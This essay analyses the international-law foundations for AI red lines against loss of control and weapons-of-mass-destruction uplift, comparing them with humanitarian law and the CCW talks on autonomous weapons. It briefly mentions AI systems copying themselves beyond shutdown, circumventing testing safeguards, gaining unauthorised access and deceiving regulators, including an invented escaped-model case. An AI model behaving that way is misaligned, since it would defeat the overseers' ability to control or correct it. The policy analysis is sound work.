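# Legal foundations for AI red lines compared with the humanitarian law behind weapons bans

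## What a legal foundation for a red line is

An artificial intelligence (AI) red line is a prohibition on a specified AI use or behaviour that applies whatever the benefits. Its legal foundation is the existing rule or principle of international law from which supporters can argue for it. Some proposed red lines have an obvious foundation. Opponents of autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention) argue from international humanitarian law, which limits how parties to an armed conflict may fight. Under its principle of distinction, parties may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Its principle of proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Its Martens Clause keeps people under the protection of custom, humanity and public conscience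 where no specific rule exists. Opponents also have a forum in the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties discuss autonomous weapons but decide by consensus.

Two other proposed red lines lack these advantages. One would forbid loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The other would forbid AI systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction. Either danger can arise in peacetime from a company's product, so advocates first have to find a body of law to base their argument on.

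The difference shows in the record of a meeting in London on 4 December 2025, where 76 experts from 16 countries discussed which AI risks nobody should permit. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, several participants wanted to present the red lines on autonomous weapons as necessary interpretations of humanitarian law. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, several preferred to rely on the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear arms. On loss of control, participants discussed bans on models that rewrite their own parameters in real time and on hidden coordination between models. To enforce these bans, they proposed holding companies to their own safety policies, making them disclose large AI workloads, and tightening restrictions automatically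 once a model reaches a set level of capability. The record cites no body of law for these bans or enforcement measures. It suggests where people in the field had and had not found law to use, though it is not a legal analysis and The Future Society cautions that the ideas did not have full consensus.

### What the campaigns ask for

The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a petition launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations have signed it, urging governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The petition mentions engineered pandemics and the growing difficulty of exerting meaningful human control, but it contains no specific red line. Its only reference to law is the demand that red lines "build upon and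 enforce existing global frameworks" and voluntary corporate commitments. It does not name those frameworks.

The organisers went further in a set of answers to common questions, though they added that the campaign endorses no particular red line. One example would prohibit deploying any AI system that makes it easier to develop weapons of mass destruction or that breaches the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions. Another would prohibit developing or deploying systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. A third would prohibit developing systems that people cannot immediately terminate once they lose meaningful control. The organisers could cite two treaties for the weapons example, but the sources they cited for the other two are not binding. For self-replication they cited a consensus among Chinese and American scientists, and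 for termination the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 document supported by experts and civil society groups.

The scientists' consensus came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The Safe AI Forum hosted the meeting with the Beijing Academy of AI, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The consensus had 24 signatories, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying.

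IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five red lines, of which two bear directly on control: a system must not be capable of copying or improving itself unless people explicitly approve and assist, and it must not act to gain undue power and influence. On weapons, the signatories wrote that no system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". Under the same red line, no system may violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. (The remaining lines concern cyberattacks and the deception of designers or regulators.)

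Those two conventions are the only existing law in the statement, and the reference to them is imprecise. An AI system cannot violate a treaty, because only the parties to a treaty can, and the parties to these two are states. The signatories may have meant conduct that would breach the conventions if a state engaged in it, or conduct that the conventions require states to suppress. A lawyer would need different articles to support each reading.

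The signatories proposed to enforce the red lines mostly through laws that did not yet exist. They wanted states to register models above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, and to make access to global markets depend on domestic rules that pass an international audit. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* added that developers must show domestic authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing.

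That last demand makes a legal foundation harder to find. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, separates red lines on uses, which restrict what people may do with a system, from red lines on behaviours, which restrict what a system may do even when somebody instructs it to. The post calls for developers to show compliance with behavioural red lines before deployment, since fines and liability cannot deter behaviour that ends in an irreversible loss of control. A law that fully implemented such a red line would therefore have to regulate how companies design their products before anyone had suffered harm. It would also have to justify holding back many products, because, as the post acknowledges, developers of many current systems built on large language models probably could not prove compliance. The bans it describes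 in the EU AI Act cover such things as manipulation, social scoring and certain uses of biometric identification, but neither of the dangers at issue here.

Governments have since taken up the two dangers without settling the legal question. In September 2026, 22 political leaders endorsed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. They wrote that developers and users of AI must act in line with international law, but did not specify which law. The call is not binding, and the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it. Britain and France signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November, with seven other governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text, which the Dutch government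 published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), covers both weapons misuse and loss of control but cites no treaty on either. It comes closest to a legal claim where policy makers recognise that legal frameworks need to clarify who answers for large-scale damage, including across borders.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The Global Call's deadline was then about five weeks away.

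### Where international law comes from and whom it binds

The usual starting point is Article 38(1) of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court. Shaw's textbook *International Law* describes it as widely recognised as the most authoritative and complete statement of the sources of international law. The article directs the court to apply treaties, custom and general principles of law. Judicial decisions and the writings of leading scholars are "subsidiary means" (wording reproduced in Emory Libraries' *International Law Basics*), which help a court find the rules but do not create them.

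A treaty binds only the states that join it, which an article on E-International Relations traces to the view that international law rests on consent. A treaty's advantage for a campaigner is its definite wording. But states had finished negotiating the BWC by 1972 and the CWC by 1993, and whether the wording of either treaty covers help from an AI model is a question of interpretation.

Customary international law consists of rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. It can bind a state that has signed no treaty, which matters because the states with the largest AI companies may stay out of a new one. But custom takes time to form, and states have had little occasion to develop a practice on escaped AI models. An argument from custom will therefore usually apply an old, general rule, such as one on harm to neighbouring states, to new facts.

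General principles of law are those a court adopts and adapts from national legal systems. According to the Peace Palace Library's research guide, they apply where neither treaty nor custom governs a matter. Principles common to many national systems tend to be broad, such as the duty to act in good faith or to repair damage one has wrongfully caused. Even if no treaty or custom governs loss of control over AI, it is hard to see how a court would derive a ban on self-copying software from such principles.

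None of the recent calls and declarations is itself a source of law in this sense. Private persons and organisations signed the Global Call and the Beijing statement, and they cannot create obligations for states. Statements by governments can count over time as evidence of what states accept as law. But the Paris Declaration gives an advocate limited help, because in it governments recognise a need to clarify responsibility for cross-border damage, and so come close to admitting that they find the present law unclear.

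International law binds states directly and mostly reaches companies only through them. The Global Call's organisers describe the usual route, in which states agree on a treaty, each party translates it into domestic law, and national regulators then license advanced AI systems, require audits and penalise violations. They would add an international verification body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A company outside the reach of such domestic law has no obligations under the treaty. A state that joins the treaty may also pass a weak statute, a risk that participants in the London meeting raised when they discussed carve-outs, loopholes and private influence on national rules.

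The clearest exceptions are in armed conflict. Humanitarian law binds organised armed groups that are parties to a conflict, and international criminal law allows courts to punish individuals for war crimes. So the campaign against autonomous weapons can invoke rules that apply to the people who fight, whereas advocates of the other two red lines usually ask what a government must do about a company.

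### Three things a foundation can do

People who speak of a legal basis for a red line may want different things from it. The most ambitious claim is that the conduct is already unlawful. If so, other states can demand that a state engaging in it stop, and nobody has to negotiate a new agreement. Existing law would only need to be interpreted, so several participants in London proposed extending the weapons treaties to AI through strategic litigation and rulings by international courts. But the International Court of Justice can decide disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and a government that dislikes the idea of a new treaty can argue that none is needed because existing law already covers the matter.

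A body of law may instead oblige states to regulate. A company's conduct then breaks no international rule, but its home state breaks one if it fails to act. Such duties often require due diligence, meaning reasonable efforts to prevent a harm rather than a guarantee that it never happens. This is much weaker than a red line, because a state could license a dangerous system, supervise it carefully and still have fulfilled its duty if the system escaped. What counts as reasonable may also depend on the activity's benefits, which a red line is supposed to disregard. Some treaties are stricter and require their parties to ban specific conduct in domestic law. For that conduct, a duty to regulate can amount to a red line.

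The most modest use of existing law is to give reasons for a new treaty. A principle or precedent may persuade states that they should agree on a prohibition, but until they do, nobody who crosses the line has broken any law, and a reluctant state can decline to join. Groups that have drafted treaties on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) are asking for new law of this kind. The post on the OECD's site suggests a framework convention, a treaty in which states typically accept general duties first and leave the details to later agreements.

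Politics partly determines how much the difference between a present duty and a future treaty matters. The Global Call's organisers point out that states concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the BWC at the height of the Cold War, so great-power rivalry does not rule out a treaty. According to The Future Society, participants in London broadly agreed that, given the competition between the major powers, working through existing coalitions and legal mechanisms was more practicable than waiting for an ambitious treaty. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) calls for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. If the participants in London were right about the politics, an argument that establishes a present duty is considerably more useful than one that recommends a future treaty, even where the duty is narrower than the red line.

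### Three test cases

Whether a body of law does any of these things depends on the facts of the case. Three invented cases cover the main possibilities.

In the munition case, an army at war launches a munition over a contested area. Its operators have chosen the area and the period of the attack. The software then selects people it classifies as enemy fighters, and the munition attacks them without anyone approving each strike. A state is acting through its armed forces in a war, which is the situation humanitarian law exists for.

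The escaped-model case involves no war. A company has trained an AI model in one country, and the model copies itself to servers in several others. Neither the company nor any government can shut all the copies down. No state ordered the escape, and nobody at the company wanted it. The case leaves open whether the copies go on to cause damage, because some rules apply only where there is damage or a risk of it, while the red line would forbid the escape itself. The leaders who signed the September 2026 call referred to milder events of this general kind, in which AI systems had circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. In Paris, developers committed to fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down model operations "within their control", but the copies in this case are outside the company's control.

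In the weapons-help case, a company releases a model to the public, and a private group with no ties to any state uses it to work towards a chemical or biological weapon. The help is material if the group gets substantially further than it would have with textbooks, search engines and other available assistance, and in this case it does. This added ability is called uplift. The company did not intend to provide it and may have trained the model to refuse such requests, but users can sometimes remove safeguards after release, a risk that the developers in Paris acknowledged. The group may not yet have produced anything. Of those involved, only the states where the company and the group operate can be parties to the BWC and CWC.

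## Distinction, proportionality and precautions applied to autonomous weapons

Humanitarian law has no rule specifically for autonomous weapons. Their opponents rely on general rules about attacks, which states wrote into Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. The United States, Israel and Türkiye never joined the protocol, but customary law still binds them. Custom is widely accepted to include the protocol's core rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, though not every detail of them.

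### The rules on attacks

Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank meets the first condition by its nature, but a school meets it only if, for example, soldiers use the building, so an object can gain or lose its status as a military objective within hours.

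Under the proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b), even an attack on a military objective is unlawful if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The protocol does not specify how much civilian harm a given advantage can justify. Because the rule compares expected harm with expected advantage, courts ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, and a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach.

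Article 57, on precautions, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify their targets, to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and to refrain from attacks they expect to be disproportionate. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive.

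Distinction, proportionality and precautions are mostly rules about how people fight, and a rifle is not illegal just because someone can shoot a civilian with it. But Article 51(4) also prohibits attacks with weapons that attackers cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the protocol requires. Under the test lawyers derive from this rule, a weapon is inherently indiscriminate if it would strike soldiers and civilians without distinction in all its normal uses. Few weapons are indiscriminate by this test. A common example is the German V-2 rocket, which its crews could not reliably aim at anything much smaller than a city.

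Article 36 requires states to apply such tests early. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This is the closest humanitarian law comes to the check before deployment that advocates of behavioural red lines want from AI developers. It is a weak version, though, because each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. A software update can also change how a weapon behaves after it has passed review. In the expert group where the CCW's parties discuss autonomous weapons, one delegation attached particular importance to legal reviews of substantive modifications to existing systems, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

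### From the rules to a prohibition

The case for prohibiting some autonomous weapons under these rules has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Applying distinction, proportionality and precautions takes judgement about the circumstances of a particular attack.
2. People must make that judgement, and they must be close enough to the attack, in time and in knowledge, to judge that attack and not merely attacks of its kind.
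3. Some autonomous weapons leave nobody in a position to do so.
4. Nobody can therefore use those weapons lawfully.

Proportionality most clearly requires judgement, because a commander must weigh two unlike things, expected civilian harm and military advantage. Distinction requires judgement too. A man with a rifle near the front may be a fighter or a farmer guarding his animals, and a soldier who has just dropped his weapon may be surrendering or reloading. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the UN human rights office doubted before the November 2026 conference that machines could make the complex assessments the law requires.

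Defenders of autonomous weapons answer that the amount of judgement required depends on where an army uses the weapon. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt has argued that a weapon unable to tell civilians from combatants might still be lawful against tanks in a remote desert or warships far from shipping lanes. If no civilians are present, there is nothing to weigh in a proportionality assessment. This is a good answer to the claim that autonomous weapons are unlawful as a class, but a much weaker defence in the munition case, where an army is searching for people in a contested area.

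The text gives some support to the requirement that people make the judgement, since Article 57 places its duties on those who plan or decide on an attack. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* accepts that the duties fall on persons and that a weapon cannot have obligations. On the American reading, however, a person does not have to examine each target. A commander can comply by deciding to use a weapon that can reasonably be expected to strike lawfully in the conditions where it will operate. On that view the commander needs reliable knowledge of how the weapon behaves, which testing could in principle provide. The protocol does not specify how close to the attack a decision must be. This part of the premise is therefore an interpretation, and probably the most contestable step in the argument.

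A more ambitious reply is that machines may come to comply with the law better than soldiers do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot can hold fire when it is unsure because it need not protect itself, and that it feels neither fear nor a wish for revenge. In September 2026, Russia told other CCW parties that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could significantly reduce harm, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. If a machine mistook civilians for fighters half as often as soldiers did, insisting on human judgement would lead to more civilian deaths.

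This reply has two problems. First, Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of civil society groups, objects that even realistic simulations only indicate how simpler, deterministic systems will behave. Second, better target recognition does not show whether an attack is proportionate. Testers can score a classifier because a person either is or is not a combatant. To score a machine on whether civilian harm was excessive, they would need a correct answer to compare with, and the only available standard is human judgement.

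Still, Arkin's argument shows a limit of the case for prohibition. The objection that a weapon will break the rules weakens as the weapon improves. Opponents who would want to ban machines from killing people even if the machines made fewer mistakes need another argument, and they usually appeal to human dignity and the public conscience.

Whether an autonomous weapon leaves nobody able to judge an attack is a factual question. Anews explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where. How much that person knows varies. A ship's crew that switches on an automatic defence against incoming missiles knows roughly what it will shoot at in the next few minutes, while an operator who sends a munition to search a town for a day knows much less. The claim that nobody can judge is most convincing for weapons whose behaviour nobody can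 predict, and for those that operate over such a wide area or for so long that predictions made at launch are unreliable.

The conclusion is therefore narrower than a ban on autonomous weapons. It is also close to what Article 51(4) already provides, so a sceptical government can say that a new prohibition would be redundant. The best answer to that objection is probably Austria's warning, at the same meeting, that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the application of international law. An explicit ban would reduce the considerable room for disagreement that exists when each state privately applies a general test to its own weapons.

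The argument also fits poorly with the idea of a red line, which applies whatever the benefits. Proportionality is a rule for weighing benefits against harm, so it cannot by itself establish a red line. Advocates respond that with certain weapons nobody can do the weighing.

### An attack approved three hours earlier

The munition case is simpler, and isolates the problem of time, if the software looks for radars instead of people. Suppose the munition can search an area for six hours for a certain type of air-defence radar. The operators know of one, which is transmitting and guiding missiles at their aircraft. Two civilians live beside it, and an attack would be expected to kill both. The commander judges that these deaths would not be excessive, given the threat to the aircraft, and approves the launch. As a safeguard, the software will attack only if it estimates that no more than two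 civilians would die.

The munition finds the radar three hours later. By then the front has moved on and the crew has abandoned the radar, so nobody will use it again, but the two civilians are still at home.

| | At launch | Three hours later |
|---|---|---|
| Expected civilian deaths | 2 | 2 |
| Limit in the software | 2 | 2 |
| Does the software permit the attack? | Yes | Yes |
| Military advantage | Substantial | None |
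| Is the attack proportionate? | Yes, in the commander's judgement | No |

The limit fails because it covers only civilian deaths and not the military advantage they are weighed against. The commander set it at two by weighing those deaths against the advantage of silencing an active radar. When that advantage disappeared, the acceptable number of deaths fell to zero, but the limit in the software stayed at two. The radar has also ceased to be a military objective, because destroying it no longer offers a definite military advantage. Attacking it would therefore be unlawful even if the civilians had left.

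A limit of zero deaths would have saved the two civilians if the sensors could detect people indoors. But it would also have ruled out the attack at launch, when the commander had good reason to think it lawful. Engineers could instead try to make the software estimate military advantage. But a radar's value depends on information such as the position of the front and the plans of both sides, which is available at headquarters but not from the munition's sensors. A radio link could supply it, but then a person might as well confirm the strike. Armies also want autonomy partly for when the enemy jams such links.

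A defender of the weapon can object that the law judges the commander by what was foreseeable at launch. Ordinary missiles also take time to arrive, and nobody can call back a shell in flight. If the crew's departure was unforeseeable, the commander committed no breach.

This is correct but incomplete, because a commander who allows six hours should expect things to change. Suppose there is a one in five chance in each hour that the crew will leave. The chance that they have gone is then about 5 per cent after fifteen minutes and about 49 per cent after three hours. A reasonable commander could ignore a 5 per cent chance but hardly one of 49 per cent, and would have to discount the advantage of a strike at three hours by almost half when judging proportionality. The duty to cancel applies when a change "becomes apparent", but if nobody is watching, nobody will notice the change. Article 57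 also requires constant care to spare civilians, so arguably an army may not operate in a way that prevents its commanders from finding out. The law is unsettled on how far that obliges an army to keep watch over a weapon it has launched.

The usual response is to limit how long the weapon operates, over what area and against what types of target. With a fifteen-minute limit, the munition would have stopped searching long before the crew left. Operators would be more likely to know who lived in a smaller area, and fewer civilians could enter it unnoticed. These limits keep the facts at the moment of attack close to those on which the commander decided, but they do not enable the software to judge anything.

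A restriction on target types addresses a different error. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this body of law, wants to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that has carried soldiers but goes back to carrying passengers before the strike. The bus was a military objective only because of its use, and it had stopped being one by the time of the strike. A warship is much less likely to become a civilian object between launch and strike. But the restriction would not have prevented the attack on the abandoned radar, because a radar built for air defence is military by nature even after its crew has left. The limit on time matters more for that error.

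All of these limits become less effective when the munition targets people. A fighter who is wounded or surrenders is immediately protected from attack. That can easily happen within fifteen minutes, and the person may look much the same to a sensor before and after.

### Human control and the ICRC's proposed bans

Campaigners use the phrase "meaningful human control" to sum up what the rules demand. The British group Article 36, named after the provision on weapons reviews, helped to popularise it. The phrase does not appear in Additional Protocol I and has no agreed definition. It usually means that people must understand how the weapon works, restrict its targets, area and period of operation to suit the circumstances, and be able to intervene where needed, so that an attack remains the result of their decision. They do not necessarily have to approve each strike. By this standard, the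 fifteen-minute radar hunt could count as under meaningful human control, but the six-hour one probably could not.

Treating control as a condition of lawful use gives weapons designers and commanders more definite guidance than a general reminder to obey the law. Article 36 (2025) wanted the expert group to preserve the clear link in its draft between control and compliance with international law. It also supported what diplomats call a two-tier approach, which Switzerland described to the group as "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others" (transcript in United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

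By December 2025 the group's draft referred to "context-appropriate" rather than "meaningful" human judgement and control, which leaves states more freedom to decide what a situation requires. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists a side discussion at the group's last session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

The ICRC proposes banning two types of autonomous weapon. One is unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. A July 2026 draft already contained this ban, and the ICRC urged states to keep it. The ICRC says the provision reflects the existing prohibition of indiscriminate weapons and attacks. To the extent that the ban corresponds to Article 51(4), states would be confirming an existing rule.

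The other ban the ICRC proposed would cover autonomous weapons that target people, meaning those designed or used to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. It gave three reasons. It finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded, sick and surrendering fighters. It expects that police and security forces would also use them, probably in breach of human rights law, which permits force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. It also fears that armed groups and criminals would acquire or modify them.

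The humanitarian-law part of this case is serious, but it does not establish that the weapons are already unlawful, and the ICRC does not claim that it does. A significant risk of violations in most realistic situations is not enough to make a weapon inherently indiscriminate. The concerns about policing and crime lie mostly outside humanitarian law. The ICRC describes its proposals as additional and complementary to existing law and says that states need to strengthen the legal framework where necessary.

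The munition case falls on this dividing line. Existing law forbids the launch if the operators cannot limit the munition's effects, or if they should expect it to attack civilians or people who are surrendering. An army could reply that it had tested the software, that the civilians had left the area and that the operating period was short. If so, a lawyer could not confidently call the launch unlawful. The ICRC's proposed ban would forbid it anyway, because the munition selects people. A red line requires a prohibition with no exception for favourable circumstances, and here that prohibition would have to come from a new treaty.

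### What states agreed in 2026

States have accepted some of this reasoning but not that it should lead to new law. In 2023 the CCW's parties asked the expert group to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument, and left open whether it would be binding. The group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair presented the result at the United Nations preparatory meeting a week later. He said the elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirm that humanitarian law applies, and set out related prohibitions and regulations. He said they also require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, call for measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and cover responsibility and accountability.

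After many drafts, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025) described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said for the record, just before the group adopted the report, that the test was what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He also distinguished a category of targets, within which the system chooses what to attack, from a specific group that the attackers have identified, such as a particular enemy formation. The definition includes systems that choose within a category. It therefore covers the munition case and the radar variant, because the munition searches for any radar of a given type. It would apparently not cover a weapon sent against one radar that the operators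 had picked out themselves.

The group's disputes over single words bear on the question of new law. The day before adoption, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained that he had deleted one paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss of the paragraph, which dealt with manufacturing among other things. Portugal reminded the group that it was not codifying or developing international law.

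Other paragraphs used "must". Türkiye said, in a statement reproduced in the United Nations transcript, that these paragraphs reflect existing obligations and bind each state only to the extent that it already has those obligations. It did not accept that they reflect settled customary law. It added that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye's reading does not determine what the text means for other states, but it makes it hard to present the elements as evidence that customary law now contains a special rule on autonomous weapons.

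The elements are useful to advocates in a more limited way, because states that oppose a treaty joined the consensus and so accepted that control and human judgement are needed to comply with the law. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions, but it also called human control an important element in ensuring compliance. This is close to the second premise of the argument for prohibition. States still disagree about how much control the law requires and who decides, and Russia wants to leave the forms and methods of control to each state.

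The ICRC did not get all it wanted. In August it complained that the draft did not ban systems that target people and no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature. In November it was still calling for a ban on systems that directly target humans. Austria, which also wants binding rules, said that the outcome "remained quite below our expectations" and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

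The United States is the most important state to hold that existing law suffices. In papers to the expert group in 2018 and 2019, it argued that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons and that autonomy can help armed forces comply, for example by making strikes more accurate or by letting a munition disable itself when it misses its target. Its Department of Defense has required designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without saying that a person must approve each target. On this view, a special prohibition might forbid weapons that would spare civilians, and governments should deal with dangerous weapons through legal reviews and training. The position is coherent, and the text of Additional Protocol I largely supports it for weapons with predictable effects. Its weakness is that it depends on each government reviewing its own weapons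 honestly and well. It also leaves other governments without an agreed limit on how long a munition may search before the commander's judgement is out of date.

Most states still want a treaty. The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee first approved a resolution on the subject in 2023, by 164 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports that the full Assembly voted 152 to 4 with 11 abstentions that December, and 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions on the next year's resolution. It notes that the 2024 resolution did not mandate negotiations because a small number of states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed it. In 2025 the General Assembly called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

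The committee approved another resolution in October 2026. The ICRC described it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The majority has changed little in size since the first committee vote, so the main change is in what states are prepared to ask for. Such resolutions are not binding. They can even count against the campaign as evidence of customary law, because states that call for negotiations on a prohibition seem to accept that it does not yet exist in the form they want.

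The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), over 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, had said by August that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch those negotiations. The proposal failed, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* reported. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Under the consensus rule, any one of the three could have blocked a decision.

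The conference agreed on a two-year mandate to "elaborate" an instrument. Its Swiss president said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" (Yeni Safak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The expert group will draft the instrument and recommend its legal nature, and a binding protocol remains possible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

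It goes further than the group's previous task of formulating elements. But Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to deliberate would solve none of the outstanding issues, and the states that objected to the word "negotiate" can object again in 2028. If they do, supporters of a ban can accept a non-binding text or leave the CCW and conclude a treaty among themselves, as other states did for landmines and cluster munitions. Until one of these things happens, an army that wants to launch the munition need only satisfy the general rules on attacks.

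## The Martens Clause argument for banning autonomous weapons

People who want to ban even autonomous weapons that reliably kill only enemy fighters often rely on the Martens Clause. Lawyers have never agreed on what the clause does, and the case for a ban depends heavily on which interpretation is right.

### From the Hague Conference to the CCW

Fyodor Fyodorovich Martens, a Russian diplomat and jurist, proposed the clause to break a deadlock at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. According to Human Rights Watch's *Heed the Call* (2018), the great powers wanted a treaty on the rights and duties of occupying armies, while smaller states thought the proposed rules gave civilians too little protection. Martens suggested declaring in the preamble that people in situations the new rules did not cover would keep the protection of international law, as it resulted from custom, the laws of humanity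 and the public conscience. Someone who took up arms against an occupier could then claim some protection, even though the treaty did not mention such fighters. The legal historian Rotem Giladi doubts that Martens meant to be conciliatory, and argues that he was promoting occupation rules that suited an expanding Russian empire. On either account, the clause arose from a dispute about occupation and was not designed as a test for weapons.

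States later gave the Martens Clause a wider role. In the 1949 Geneva Conventions, it appears in the articles on withdrawal to make clear that a state leaving a convention still has obligations under other international law. In Additional Protocol I, it is among the general principles in the opening article. Under Article 1(2), where no treaty covers a case, both civilians and combatants "remain under the protection" of international legal principles, which come from custom, humanity and the public conscience.

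The CCW's preamble has nearly the same wording. Lawyers use a preamble to interpret the rest of a treaty, though it does not create binding rules by itself. The CCW's preamble is useful to campaigners because some parties to the CCW, including the United States, never joined the protocol. Most treaties that have banned weapons since 1925 contain some version of the clause, although the CWC does not.

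### A reminder, a guide or a source of law

In a 2017 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, the philosopher Robert Sparrow distinguished narrow, moderate and broad readings of the Martens Clause. He noted that powerful states have typically preferred the narrow one.

On the narrow reading, the clause only restates that custom still binds states on matters a treaty does not cover. Anyone who objects to a weapon must then find a customary rule against it, which would apply even without the clause. Human Rights Watch objects that this makes the clause's references to humanity and public conscience redundant, although interpreters are supposed to give every term in a treaty some meaning. The objection has force, but diplomats do sometimes agree on redundant wording to end a deadlock.

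The moderate reading is that the clause guides interpretation. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese held that where a rule of humanitarian law is in doubt, lawyers should interpret it in line with standards of humanity and the demands of public conscience. On this reading, the clause cannot create a prohibition, but it can affect how strict an ambiguous one is.

On the broad reading, humanity and public conscience are sources of law, so a weapon that offends against either is unlawful even if no treaty or customary rule forbids it. Supporters can cite the 1948 Krupp case, in which an American military tribunal at Nuremberg called the clause "much more than a pious declaration" and treated it as a legal standard for cases the treaties did not cover. But under this reading, states would have to obey prohibitions they had never accepted, and somebody would have to decide what humanity and conscience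 require.

### The Nuclear Weapons opinion

Governments argued over these readings at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) after the UN General Assembly asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Russia argued that the clause had expired. The 1899 version was to apply until states issued a more complete code of the laws of war, and Russia said they had done so in 1949 and 1977. This argument was not strong, since the 1977 protocol repeats the clause without that time limit. The United Kingdom took the narrow reading. It accepted that nuclear weapons are not lawful just because no treaty specifically prohibits them, but said that the clause does not make them unlawful either, and that opponents had to identify a customary rule against them.

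The ICJ (1996) rejected Russia's position in its advisory opinion. It held that the clause's "continuing existence and applicability is not to be doubted" and that the clause binds all states as customary law. It also called the clause an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology, a remark that Human Rights Watch quotes in support of a ban on autonomous weapons.

The Court used the clause more modestly than that remark suggests. It cited the clause to affirm that humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons, even though most of that law's principles predate them. This was hardly controversial. The Court's vice-president, Stephen Schwebel, agreed in one of the dissents that the principles must cover later inventions and that the clause implies this, according to a copy posted by LASG.

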